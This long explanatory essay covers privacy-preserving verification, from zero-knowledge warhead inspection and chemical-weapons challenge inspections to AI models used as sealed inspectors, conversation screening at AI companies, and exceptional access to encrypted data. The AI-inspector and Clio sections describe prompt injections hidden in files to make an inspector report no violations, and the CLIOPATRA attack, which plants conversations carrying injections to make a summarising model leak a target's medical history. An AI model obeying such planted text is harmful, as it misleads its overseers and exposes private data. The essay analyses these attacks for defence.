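The device times neutrons as they fly through the object to a detector two meters away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy. Uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, strongly absorbs neutrons that would take about 56 microseconds to arrive. The device counts neutrons only in a window around that time and in a second window where uranium absorbs few, then shows the two totals on a row of lights. The ratio of the first total to the second is low when there is a lot of uranium-235 in the neutrons' path.

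In the test, the ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The gap was six times the measurement uncertainty, too large to plausibly be chance. The limit to two windows is needed because recording the whole range of arrival times would give inspectors data that a host would not want them to have. In *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System*, Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues (2026) recorded the whole range with a related portable system and, within two hours, had enough data to estimate the composition of uranium and plutonium samples to within 5% and 6%, respectively.

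The new device is far from ready for use in a treaty. The test objects were flat plates, much simpler than a warhead, and the two kinds of uranium were at opposite extremes. The neutron source was unstable, so the main result uses only the two days when it was stable. Someone could also tamper with a part before delivery, and the detector and cables need to be checked too. The device's simplicity makes those checks more realistic than inspecting a modern chip.

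### A measurement with nothing to hide

An information barrier collects secret information and then protects it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method that never collects it. The method is a physical version of the cups-and-balls proof, using neutrons instead of balls.

A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and hits an array of detectors filled with tiny droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in place for counting. Normally the bubbles would form an image of the warhead, with fewer bubbles behind the dense parts than behind the gaps. The host prevents this by secretly loading each detector with bubbles beforehand.

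The two sides first agree on the total a detector would register with nothing in the beam. Glaser (2015) used 5,000 in simulations. The host then gives each detector 5,000 bubbles minus the number the host expects from a genuine warhead. The other figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Position of detector | Preload | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Total if some plutonium is missing |
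|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the warhead | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Behind the casing | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Behind the plutonium | 3,800 | 1,200 | 5,000 | 5,500 |

A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 5,000 counts, the same as with nothing in the beam, so the inspector sees a blank image and learns nothing about the design. If the host has removed plutonium, more neutrons get through and a bright patch appears.

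The totals vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count, which is about 71 for a count of 5,000. Roughly 95% of the detectors should therefore show between 4,860 and 5,140. An excess of 500 is about seven times the typical variation, far too large to be explained by chance.

The variation in bubble counts could also leak information. If the host put exactly 3,800 bubbles in a detector every time, only the other 1,200 would vary, so the total count would vary by about 35 instead of 71. After enough measurements, an inspector could use the steadier detectors to work out where the warhead is thickest. The host therefore makes the preload with neutrons too, so that it varies by the amount needed to make every detector equally noisy.

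A dishonest host could still prepare a preload to match a fake. To guard against this, the host presents a trusted reference warhead, the object to be tested and two preloaded arrays, and the inspector randomly chooses which array goes with which object. If the tested object is a fake, the host's best plan is to match one array to the reference and the other to the fake. This works only if the inspector chooses the intended pairing, which has a probability of one half. With the other pairing, both images come out wrong.

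Each further round needs new preloads and a new random choice. The inspector catches a cheating host within *k* rounds with probability 1 − 1/2*ᵏ*, which is 50% after one round, about 97% after five and 99.9% after ten.

The 2012 version hid the counts differently. Both detectors started at the same random number and rolled over like a car's odometer, so a counter that ran from 0 to 7 would go from 5 to 1 after four more counts. Neither reading meant anything alone, but the difference between them showed whether the objects matched. In simulations, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium, as well as its replacement with lead or plutonium oxide.

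### What can go wrong

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the method in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it could be useful with other kinds of detectors. They were less convinced that the method would protect secrets in practice, because only a successful match produces a blank image. Any mismatch exposes part of the preload, which is a negative image of the warhead.

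An honest host could cause a mismatch by accident. If the warhead sits slightly out of line, its edges show up in the image. An error too small to see in one inspection could become visible when inspectors combine the results of many. If the neutron source failed to switch on, inspectors would see the entire preload. They would also want proof that the equipment rejects fakes, but demonstrating this would leak secrets in the same way. One remedy is to shuffle the detectors after the measurement and count the bubbles without recording each detector's position, although Marleau and colleagues were not sure even this would be safe.

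Repeating rounds is also harder than in cryptography, where a computer can run another one with little extra time or computation. Marleau and colleagues estimated that each measurement might take from tens of minutes to hours, and considered more than a few tens per object unrealistic. Ten rounds would fit within that limit, but both sides would find it hard to dismiss a single failed round as bad luck.

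### From simulations to experiments

A team at Princeton tested the preloading idea in 2016 with blocks of aluminum and steel in place of a warhead. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a blank result across seven detectors. The team then tried four altered arrangements, and three gave clearly different results. The fourth, with one steel block swapped for aluminum, gave a borderline result that would occur by chance about once in 77 tries. The team used no nuclear material and viewed the blocks from only one direction.

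Another weakness of this method is that fast neutrons pass through different isotopes of heavy elements in almost the same way. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) warned in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* that a host might still pass inspection after replacing weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium or depleted uranium, which are much less valuable for weapons.

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed a method that can tell isotopes apart. High-energy X-rays pass through the warhead, and each isotope absorbs particular energies. The beam then hits a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. The foil re-emits some of the X-rays toward a single detector, whose reading depends on both the warhead and the foil. Inspectors can compare the readings for two objects,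 but they can't separate the warhead's contribution from the foil's. In simulations of a Soviet warhead, two 21-second measurements were enough to expose standard types of fake. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian distinguished stand-ins for real warheads from stand-ins for fake ones in the laboratory.

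A single number reveals little about an object's shape, but a long series taken from different positions could reveal more. Fichtlscherer and colleagues developed a way to reconstruct a simple, symmetrical object from such a series. Their mathematics doesn't include the foil, so it doesn't show that an inspector could defeat the whole system. Still, it suggests that a treaty should cap the number of measurements, much as SecureDNA limits queries to keep anyone from working out its list.

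Hecla and Danagoulian combined the two approaches. They proposed using slow neutrons, which different isotopes absorb differently, and placing a mask in front of the pit, the hollow plutonium sphere at the center of a weapon. The mask is thick where the pit is thin and thin where it is thick, so together they look like a flat plate. In simulations, about 100,000 neutrons were enough to detect a fake pit made of reactor-grade plutonium. A research reactor could supply them in a fraction of a second, and a compact accelerator in about 12 seconds. An inspector might still learn an upper limit on the pit's mass, but the host could add material to the mask until the limit was useless. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) then showed experimentally that such a system is feasible. The 2026 device without computers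 builds on that work.

### Where a trusted template comes from

The template methods establish only that two objects are alike. Marleau and colleagues wrote that even if all the objects a host presented were identical, they could all match "an empty container". The inspectors need at least one object that they know to be a warhead, and no measurement in these protocols can establish that an object is one.

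The usual proposal for obtaining a genuine warhead is to take one from a missile that is ready for use. In Hecla and Danagoulian's procedure, inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a warhead at random. A country that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to put dummy warheads on them. For more confidence, the inspectors can take warheads from several missiles and compare them.

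This is a sensible argument, but it applies only to weapons that a country deploys. Inspectors would have no reference for a retired design or for a short-range warhead that the host keeps in a depot, and past treaties left those weapons out. The inspectors and the host must also guard the reference warhead jointly from then on, because later comparisons with it would prove little if either side could have reached it alone between inspections.

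Reliable records could supply some of the missing history, and Perry and Zhukov designed a "warhead passport" to provide them. Whenever a warhead moves or changes status, its owner sends the other country a code that commits the owner to the new record without revealing it. Each code is linked to earlier ones, so the owner can't rewrite the history. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the change obeyed the treaty, for example that the warhead did not go to an undeclared site. The other country can occasionally ask to see selected records and check them against the codes. The system combines American and Russian hash functions, so neither country has to rely entirely on the other's.

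The codes cannot show that the first record was true or that the owner listed every warhead. Perry and Zhukov reply that both countries already need accurate databases to avoid losing weapons, and that a second, false database would be risky to maintain. Their argument is persuasive for weapons in regular use but weaker for a small reserve that a government hid from the start, so passports would work better alongside physical inspections than in place of them.

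### Managed access for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, relies more on negotiated rules than on special equipment. Any member that suspects a violation can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected country cannot refuse, and the convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

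Because the site might be a military base or a factory full of trade secrets, the inspected country can manage the inspectors' access in several ways:

- It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers.
- It can limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains chemicals covered by the convention, or the products of their breakdown.
- It can let the inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random instead of opening all of them.
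- In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

A country that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way. For instance, if a covered machine is too small to be a chemical reactor, the host could show this by letting inspectors measure the cover.

Random selection gives a chance of detection rather than certainty. If one of a site's 20 rooms holds illegal weapons and inspectors may enter five, they have a 25% chance of finding the weapons. If two rooms hold them, the chance of finding at least one of those rooms rises to about 45%. The host can't know beforehand which rooms will be inspected, so even modest odds may deter cheating.

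The time limits protect both sides. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. That may be long enough to move a stockpile, though removing every chemical trace would be harder. The inspectors can therefore monitor the exits while they wait. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

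No member had requested a challenge inspection by early 2025. Governments may fear that a search would find nothing and embarrass them, or that the accused country would demand one in return. The rules are carefully designed, but nobody knows how they would work against a host determined to hide something. The convention's routine inspections of declared sites are better evidence that companies and governments will accept inspectors who look only for listed chemicals.

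### Inspections after New START

New START expired in February 2026, but its inspections had stopped in March 2020, when the United States and Russia suspended them because of the pandemic. Russia blocked their return in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Covers and agreed procedures had protected the weapons' secrets for about a decade, but the inspections still required both countries' consent.

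After the treaty expired, the two governments reportedly had an informal understanding to avoid drastic steps for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). In late September the Kremlin complained that negotiations should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

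No treaty now lets American and Russian inspectors count each other's nuclear weapons. Each country has to rely on satellites and other intelligence, which can show missile silos but not what is inside a storage bunker. International inspectors still visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the IAEA still checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

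## Using AI systems as inspectors that report only violations

The machines in a warhead inspection measure one thing, and DNA and image monitors look for close matches to items on a list. Neither approach suits an act that takes a different form each time. Someone planning an attack might describe it in any words, spread over weeks of messages that each look harmless. A human investigator could recognize the plan, but only by reading everything.

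An AI inspector is a model that examines private material instead of investigators. It runs inside a sealed computer system, judges whether the material shows a specific violation, and reports only the verdict. The investigators see neither the material nor the model's notes. Because the model can weigh context, it might distinguish a bomb plot in a novel from a real one, although it would still have to guess at intent.

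### Drexler's design

Eric Drexler sketched such a system in his 2024 newsletter post *Security without Dystopia*. AI systems would work inside a security boundary, with access to rich sources of information. They could follow any clue but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators would stay outside the boundary, under several controls:

- A query budget caps the number of questions they may ask.
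- Filters reject questions that have nothing to do with the case.
- Time windows can open recent records to deal with an active threat while older ones stay sealed.
- Sensitive steps need the agreement of several parties, each holding a key, and overseers can withdraw a permission after abuse.
- Substantial evidence of a serious threat unlocks broader information, much as a subpoena does.

If each query covers one person, a budget of 1,000 queries a year would let investigators in a country of 50 million ask about at most one resident in 50,000. The rules therefore also have to restrict what investigators can ask in a single query, because the answer to "Who attended Saturday's protest?" could identify everyone who was there. Even 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among a million. The budget also limits only the investigators, while the AI reads everyone's data all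 the time, so the protection against mass surveillance depends on the boundary around the AI.

Drexler leaves open how much evidence counts as substantial and who decides. If the AI's own flag were enough, false alarms would expose innocent people, as they do with detection dogs. Most flags for rare acts are wrong, so a designer should require evidence from a separate source. Drexler warns that larger systems are more complex and can fail or be attacked in more ways.

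### A scope written in words

An operator can change what an AI inspector reports by editing its instructions. Changing "report plans to attack people" to "report plans to organize a strike" takes a few seconds, and the inspector would do the new job about as well as the old one. This makes it much more tempting to redirect than a sensor that can detect only one thing. An operator with a radiation detector, for example, would have to build a different machine to find pamphlets. A software update can also shift an AI inspector's scope by accident, if the new model applies the same instructions more broadly.

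The verdict may also be wrong. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) examined the automated safety checks that the AI company Anthropic ran on its users' conversations. The checks often flagged harmless conversations about résumés, programming, network security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

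People under inspection can also try to manipulate an AI inspector through prompt injection, which is text written to give an AI model new instructions. For example, a company that has broken the rules could hide a sentence in its files instructing the inspector to report no violations.

Designers can partly address this by making changes to the inspector's software detectable. Some chips have a protected area that hides data even from the computer's owner. The chip can also sign a hash of the software it is running, a step called remote attestation. If the hash covers the inspector's instructions, outsiders can see when anyone has changed them.

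Attestation helps only if outsiders can match the hash to source code that someone has reviewed. This requires that anyone who compiles the published code get an identical program. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, neither Apple nor Meta had fully achieved this for the secure clouds where they run AI models.

Publishing the instructions involves the same trade-off as publishing a target list, since an attacker could test a message on a similar model and reword it until it passes. Limiting the output is safer, because a free-text report could contain anything the model had read, while an answer of "violation" or "no violation" reveals very little each time. None of these measures would stop a government from changing the instructions openly and legally.

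Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, introduced a Google system that combines several of these protections, though its purpose is to learn how people use AI features on their devices. An analyst writes a question, a language model inside secure hardware applies it to each user's data, and the system releases only approximate totals. Tandon (2026), in *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*, explains that the system adds random noise to the totals to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. Tandon's slides give a setting of ε = 1 for one step, which roughly means that adding or removing one user changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*, or about 2.7.

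This is good evidence that a model can read private data in a sealed system with tightly limited output. But the noise that protects each user would also hide the single offender whom a monitor needs to find.

### How AI companies screen conversations

AI companies already use models to look for specific dangers in their customers' conversations, though they don't seal out their own staff. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT:

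1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, models that reason about the text, hash matching and blocklists.
2. Trained employees read a flagged conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
3. A small share of cases get a deeper investigation, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones.
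4. OpenAI notifies the police if conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

A flag exposes much more than whether a violation occurred. Users can appeal a ban. Under a policy OpenAI adopted in January (OpenAI, 2026), governments that want user data for their own reasons need valid legal process, unless OpenAI believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

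In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account for violent content. Employees reviewed it and banned the user but did not tell the police. Canadian police allege that the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that the reviewers had not seen credible and imminent planning. The letter said OpenAI had since made its reporting criteria more flexible, because a user might never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and would report the account under the new criteria. OpenAI also found that the suspect had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

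The monitor flagged the right person, but the company didn't report the case to the police because it fell below the reporting threshold. A lower threshold would have sent the police this case, along with an unknown number of others in which people were writing fiction or venting. When OpenAI disclosed earlier that it might report users, people were furious, as Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism. After the shooting, however, *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), published by a University of Minnesota law journal, called for a law requiring companies to report clear threats, with independent experts judging borderline cases.

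According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The planned report would be most useful if it included the number of conversations the system flagged and the number of referrals in which police found a real threat. By contrast, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of the year, roughly 300 times as many per quarter as the police referrals. Known images are much easier to identify than intentions, and US law requires companies to report child abuse material they find.

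OpenAI has also written some rules that don't depend on intent. In October it announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, even if they showed no sign of violent intent. Software can apply such rules more consistently, but they also limit what a student can find out for a history assignment.

Screening can also fail because a team is too small or a filter is not running. A Pulitzer Center story, *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, reported that a tiny team could not keep up with the disturbing messages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats by contractors between May 2025 and April 2026.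 Regular test messages in every part of a service would show an operator whether its monitor is switched on.

OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even the company can't read them. Automated systems would still look for serious dangers, and only the most serious cases could reach a small, vetted team. This would be closer to Drexler's design, but the encryption would need a built-in exception for flagged conversations.

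### Seeing patterns without reading conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its AI model, Claude, without having employees read their conversations. Clio works in five stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
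3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
5. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy for analysts to explore.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so an operator could examine a billion conversations for less than $500,000. The low cost helps researchers, but it would also help a government that wanted to monitor everyone.

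Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules, and for that purpose it turns off some of the protections.

| | Research | Safety investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Small clusters | Discarded | Kept |
| Final check for private details | Yes | No |
| Link to individual accounts | No | Possible |
| Who sees the results | Analysts | A few authorized employees |

Clio's safety runs have uncovered networks of automated spam accounts that no single conversation would have revealed. They also show that Clio's narrowness depends partly on its settings. Users have to trust Anthropic's policies and access controls to keep the safety runs separate from Clio's other use.

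*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an attacker can use Clio's minimum cluster size to expose the users it is meant to protect. Suppose Clio discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the target's, each with a prompt injection for the model that writes the summaries. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster is kept and its summary reveals the target's illness. The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, almost always correctly. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

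Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it to study their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that each group received results from about 250,000 conversations without seeing the conversations. Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks to identify users but could not.

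The two sides disagree about whether anyone could plant conversations in the real system. Anthropic considers it impractical, since it samples at random and publishes the dates only afterward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or a friend of one, might know a study's design in advance. Sampling makes it hard to attack a particular person. If a study used 1% of conversations, the attacker would need to plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1% chance of being included. But the Imperial team worked from finished results, so its audit is weak evidence about planted conversations. A formal guarantee would be more reassuring, and *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool that uses differential privacy to provide one.

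When conversations are hidden, a badly worded question can put them in misleading categories, and nobody can check the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. The appendix recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Designers of AI inspectors should do the same and, before using a question, test its exact wording on realistic material that people are allowed to read.

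### Checking how a company trains its models

Similar tools could let outsiders inspect AI companies. Suppose an agreement capped the computation anyone may use to train a model. Much as in warhead inspections, a company would have to show that it had stayed under the cap without revealing its data, its methods or the model's weights (the numbers learned in training).

In 2023 Bluemke and colleagues considered the related question of how users could know that the model answering them was the one an auditor had approved. They suggested a public registry of audited models, with cryptographic evidence that a company was running the registered version.

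The same year, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify compliance with rules on training itself. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a training transcript, a record detailed enough for inspectors to rerun parts of the training and check that they produced those snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could collect a large number of unmonitored chips.

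Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If a secret training run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, checking 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, provided the snapshots were intact.

Parts of this have worked in experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2021 demonstration of a method for checking training transcripts and several systems that use zero-knowledge proofs to audit AI models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how to locate chips, confirm that known chips are not part of a large training run, and check that safety test results are authentic. Both mostly describe arrangements that governments have yet to build.

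Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal the least, but they have been slow to produce. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system that took 15 minutes to prove that a company had correctly carried out one training step on a model with 10 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading language model. At that rate, a proof covering 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days to produce, although an inspector could check it in a fraction of a second.

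Secure hardware is much faster. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024. An auditor's test could run next to the model inside the protected area, and only the result would come out. But the company or country under inspection has the chips in its own building, where it could tamper with them. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which a device costing less than $1,000 reads secret keys from Intel and AMD's secure hardware through the computer's memory. Someone with those keys could forge a chip's signed attestation, so inspectors would need seals on the machines or regular visits to the data center before they could rely on one.

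## Giving investigators access to encrypted data

Investigators usually have to open a flagged message or file to find out whether it shows a crime. If only the sender and recipient hold the keys, investigators can't open it even with a judge's authorization. Exceptional access is a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data with legal authorization. To stay narrow, it would have to open one suspect's data only once there are good grounds for suspicion, and keep everyone else's data closed to both the authorities and thieves.

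### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration announced a voluntary program that would make phone calls more secure while letting the police listen in, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993). The program relied on Clipper, an encryption chip from the National Security Agency that manufacturers could build into telephones. Clipper used key escrow, a form of exceptional access in which third parties hold a copy of the decryption key. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split between the Treasury Department and NIST.

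An official question-and-answer text that Godwin (1994) posted to a mailing list explains how a wiretap would work:

1. Agents get legal authorization, normally a court order, and intercept the call. The chip sends a short block of data with the call, which identifies the device and contains the call's key in encrypted form.
2. The agents show both agencies proof of the authorization, and each agency releases its part of the device's key.
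3. The agents combine the parts, recover the call's key and listen.

Splitting the key between two agencies protected against a corrupt official at one of them. But both agencies answered to the same president, so the split gave much less protection against a government that wanted to misuse the system. The device's key also never changed, so once agents had it, they could decrypt any call they had recorded from that phone. The rules required them to stop when the court order ran out, but the technology did not enforce this.

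Clipper became a federal standard in February 1994, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the escrow feature and keep the encryption.

Criminals could also avoid a voluntary chip by using free encryption software, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, key escrow met massive public opposition, and Clipper had failed by 1996. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was the industry's warning that escrow would hold back the global growth of American technology companies, though it acknowledges that nobody knows for certain.

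By then, as the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) noted, "escrow" had also come to mean backup copies of keys that companies might lose. Businesses want backup keys for their stored files, but almost nobody needs one for a phone call, so escrow for calls was hard to sell as a service to customers.

### The case against exceptional access

Governments returned to the idea in the 2010s, when phones and messaging apps began to encrypt data by default. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), written by 15 computer scientists, was the best-known reply. Many of them later wrote *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which argues against scanning phones.

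The first objection concerns forward secrecy. A modern messaging app uses a key briefly and then deletes it, so a thief who breaks into a phone today can't decrypt messages intercepted last year. Investigators who want to read old messages need a key that lasts, and anyone who steals that key can read everything it covers. The holder of an escrowed key may also be able to forge messages, which would make messages less reliable as evidence.

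Exceptional access also makes a system more complex. Engineers still find serious flaws in ordinary encryption software, which has a simpler job. An access system has to verify warrants, work with thousands of police agencies and respond quickly. It often has to do this in secret, which gives outsiders fewer chances to find its mistakes. The keys, or the people who can use them, also become a concentrated target, because a hacker could attack one key store instead of a million phones.

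The last objection, which also applies to phone scanning, is that a company able to meet one government's demands will face the same demands from others. A person from one country may use an app from a second while traveling in a third, and it isn't clear which country's courts should have access. Good engineering could reduce some of the other risks, but someone would still have to decide which governments deserve a key.

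Phone networks offer evidence because many already have built-in wiretapping. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed what happened in *IEEE Spectrum* magazine in 2007. An upgrade had added lawful interception software to the network's switches, but Vodafone was not using it and had not bought the companion system that tracks authorized taps. The intruders secretly activated the software and sent copies of calls to prepaid phones. The taps ran for months, until the intruders updated their own program and some text messages stopped arriving.

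A 1994 law requires US carriers to build interception into their networks. In 2024 investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of the largest carriers. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. Such information could show a foreign government which of its spies the FBI was watching. That December, US officials advised people to use end-to-end encrypted apps.

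The Greek case is the stronger evidence because the access feature itself made the spying possible. Salt Typhoon entered through weaknesses in ordinary network equipment and could have done a lot of damage without any interception system. Neither case involved escrowed keys, which a government would probably guard better than Vodafone guarded its switches. But both show that intelligence services will target lawful interception systems, and that a company may not notice for months.

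### The case for access

The High-Level Group on access to data for effective law enforcement (2024), which advised the EU, observed that almost every criminal investigation now has a digital component. The European Commission's *Lawful access to data* (2025) reports that around 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence. The Commission states elsewhere that around 70% of popular chat platforms have end-to-end encryption. Police argue that this encryption protects criminals from court-approved searches, and that no other place protects them so completely. A British government spokesperson said that a judge can authorize access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that "the online world is no different" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

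The principle is reasonable, but the numbers don't show how often encryption stops an investigation. Electronic evidence includes camera footage, bank records and location data, which police can often obtain. In 2018, the FBI admitted that it had badly overstated the number of phones it couldn't open. It had reported nearly 7,800 for the previous year, but The Washington Post reported that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. On the other hand, police can't count the crimes they never learn about because nobody could read the messages.

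*Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, a 2018 report by the US National Academies, is more useful to a designer. The committee accepted that encryption sometimes keeps investigators from evidence they have a legal right to collect. It found that alternatives, such as hacking a suspect's phone or relying on metadata (records of who contacted whom and when), would not always make up for the loss. It also accepted that exceptional access would weaken security to some degree. It did not recommend for or against access, but proposed eight questions to ask of any specific plan, including how reliably and quickly it would work, how it would affect security and civil liberties, who would pay, how other countries would respond, and whether anyone could oversee it.

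The committee's approach moves the argument from exceptional access in general to particular designs. *Keys Under Doormats* had also asked for specifics, since nobody can test the security of a system that its supporters haven't described.

### Designs meant to stay narrow

Researchers and officials have since proposed three quite different ways to keep access narrow.

In a 2018 Lawfare essay, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, the British officials who later defended scanning for known images, suggested that a messaging company could silently add the police to a suspect's chat. The company already keeps the directory where each phone looks up which keys to use. It would add a police key, and the sender's phone would encrypt an extra copy of each message for the police, leaving the encryption itself intact. Levy and Robinson compared the method to the crocodile clips that police once attached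 to phone lines. Martin recalls that they expected the details of any such scheme to become public. They also expected that criminals would not simply move to another service.

The police would not get messages sent before they joined, so this is narrower than Clipper. But the app has to hide the extra participant, so every customer's phone needs software that can hide a listener from the phone's owner. In 2019, a group of 47 companies, organizations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, objected that this would destroy the trust that secure messaging depends on. Anyone who gained control of the company's directory could use the same feature, much as the intruders in Athens sent copies of calls to their own phones. Once the feature exists, monitoring another suspect also takes almost no extra work.

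Charles Wright and Mayank Varia tried to solve that last problem in *Crypto Crumple Zones* (2018). They would deliberately make each message breakable at a high price, without anyone holding a spare key. In a simplified version, the sender's phone locks a message with one of 2 million possible values, and each guess costs investigators one cent in computing. On average they would have to try half the values, which would cost $10,000. The recipient already knows the value, so pays nothing.

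Wright and Varia estimated that a designer could set the price of opening each message between $1,000 and $1 million. Anyone who wanted to open a first message would also have to solve a separate puzzle, at a one-time cost of $100 million to several billion dollars, which would keep out ordinary criminals.

At $10,000 per decryption, opening one message from each of 100 targets would cost $1 million. One message from each of a million targets would cost $10 billion, roughly the FBI's annual budget. A government could therefore afford to investigate a few people but not to read everyone's messages, even if it ignored its own laws.

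The price would cause problems for legitimate investigations, though. Reading all 5,000 messages a suspect had sent would cost $50 million, so the police would need to know in advance which ones mattered. The price would also fall as computers improved. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a $10,000 message would cost about $310 after ten years, and a government that had stored a million of them could read them all for about $310 million. A rich foreign government could pay too, and someone could steal the solution to the one-time puzzle from whoever solved it first.

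Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer took a third approach in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), limiting access through publicity instead of price. Green had earlier co-written *Keys Under Doormats*. In their design, a warrant works only after it is logged in a public record, which hides the suspect's name but lets everyone see how the authorities are using the system.

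For future messages, the phone encrypts an extra copy using the current state of the record. If the user is under an active warrant, which the phone can't detect, investigators can read the copy. Otherwise the copy contains no information about the message, so a thief with the government's key couldn't read the messages of people who were never under a warrant. This solves much of the problem of concentrated targets.

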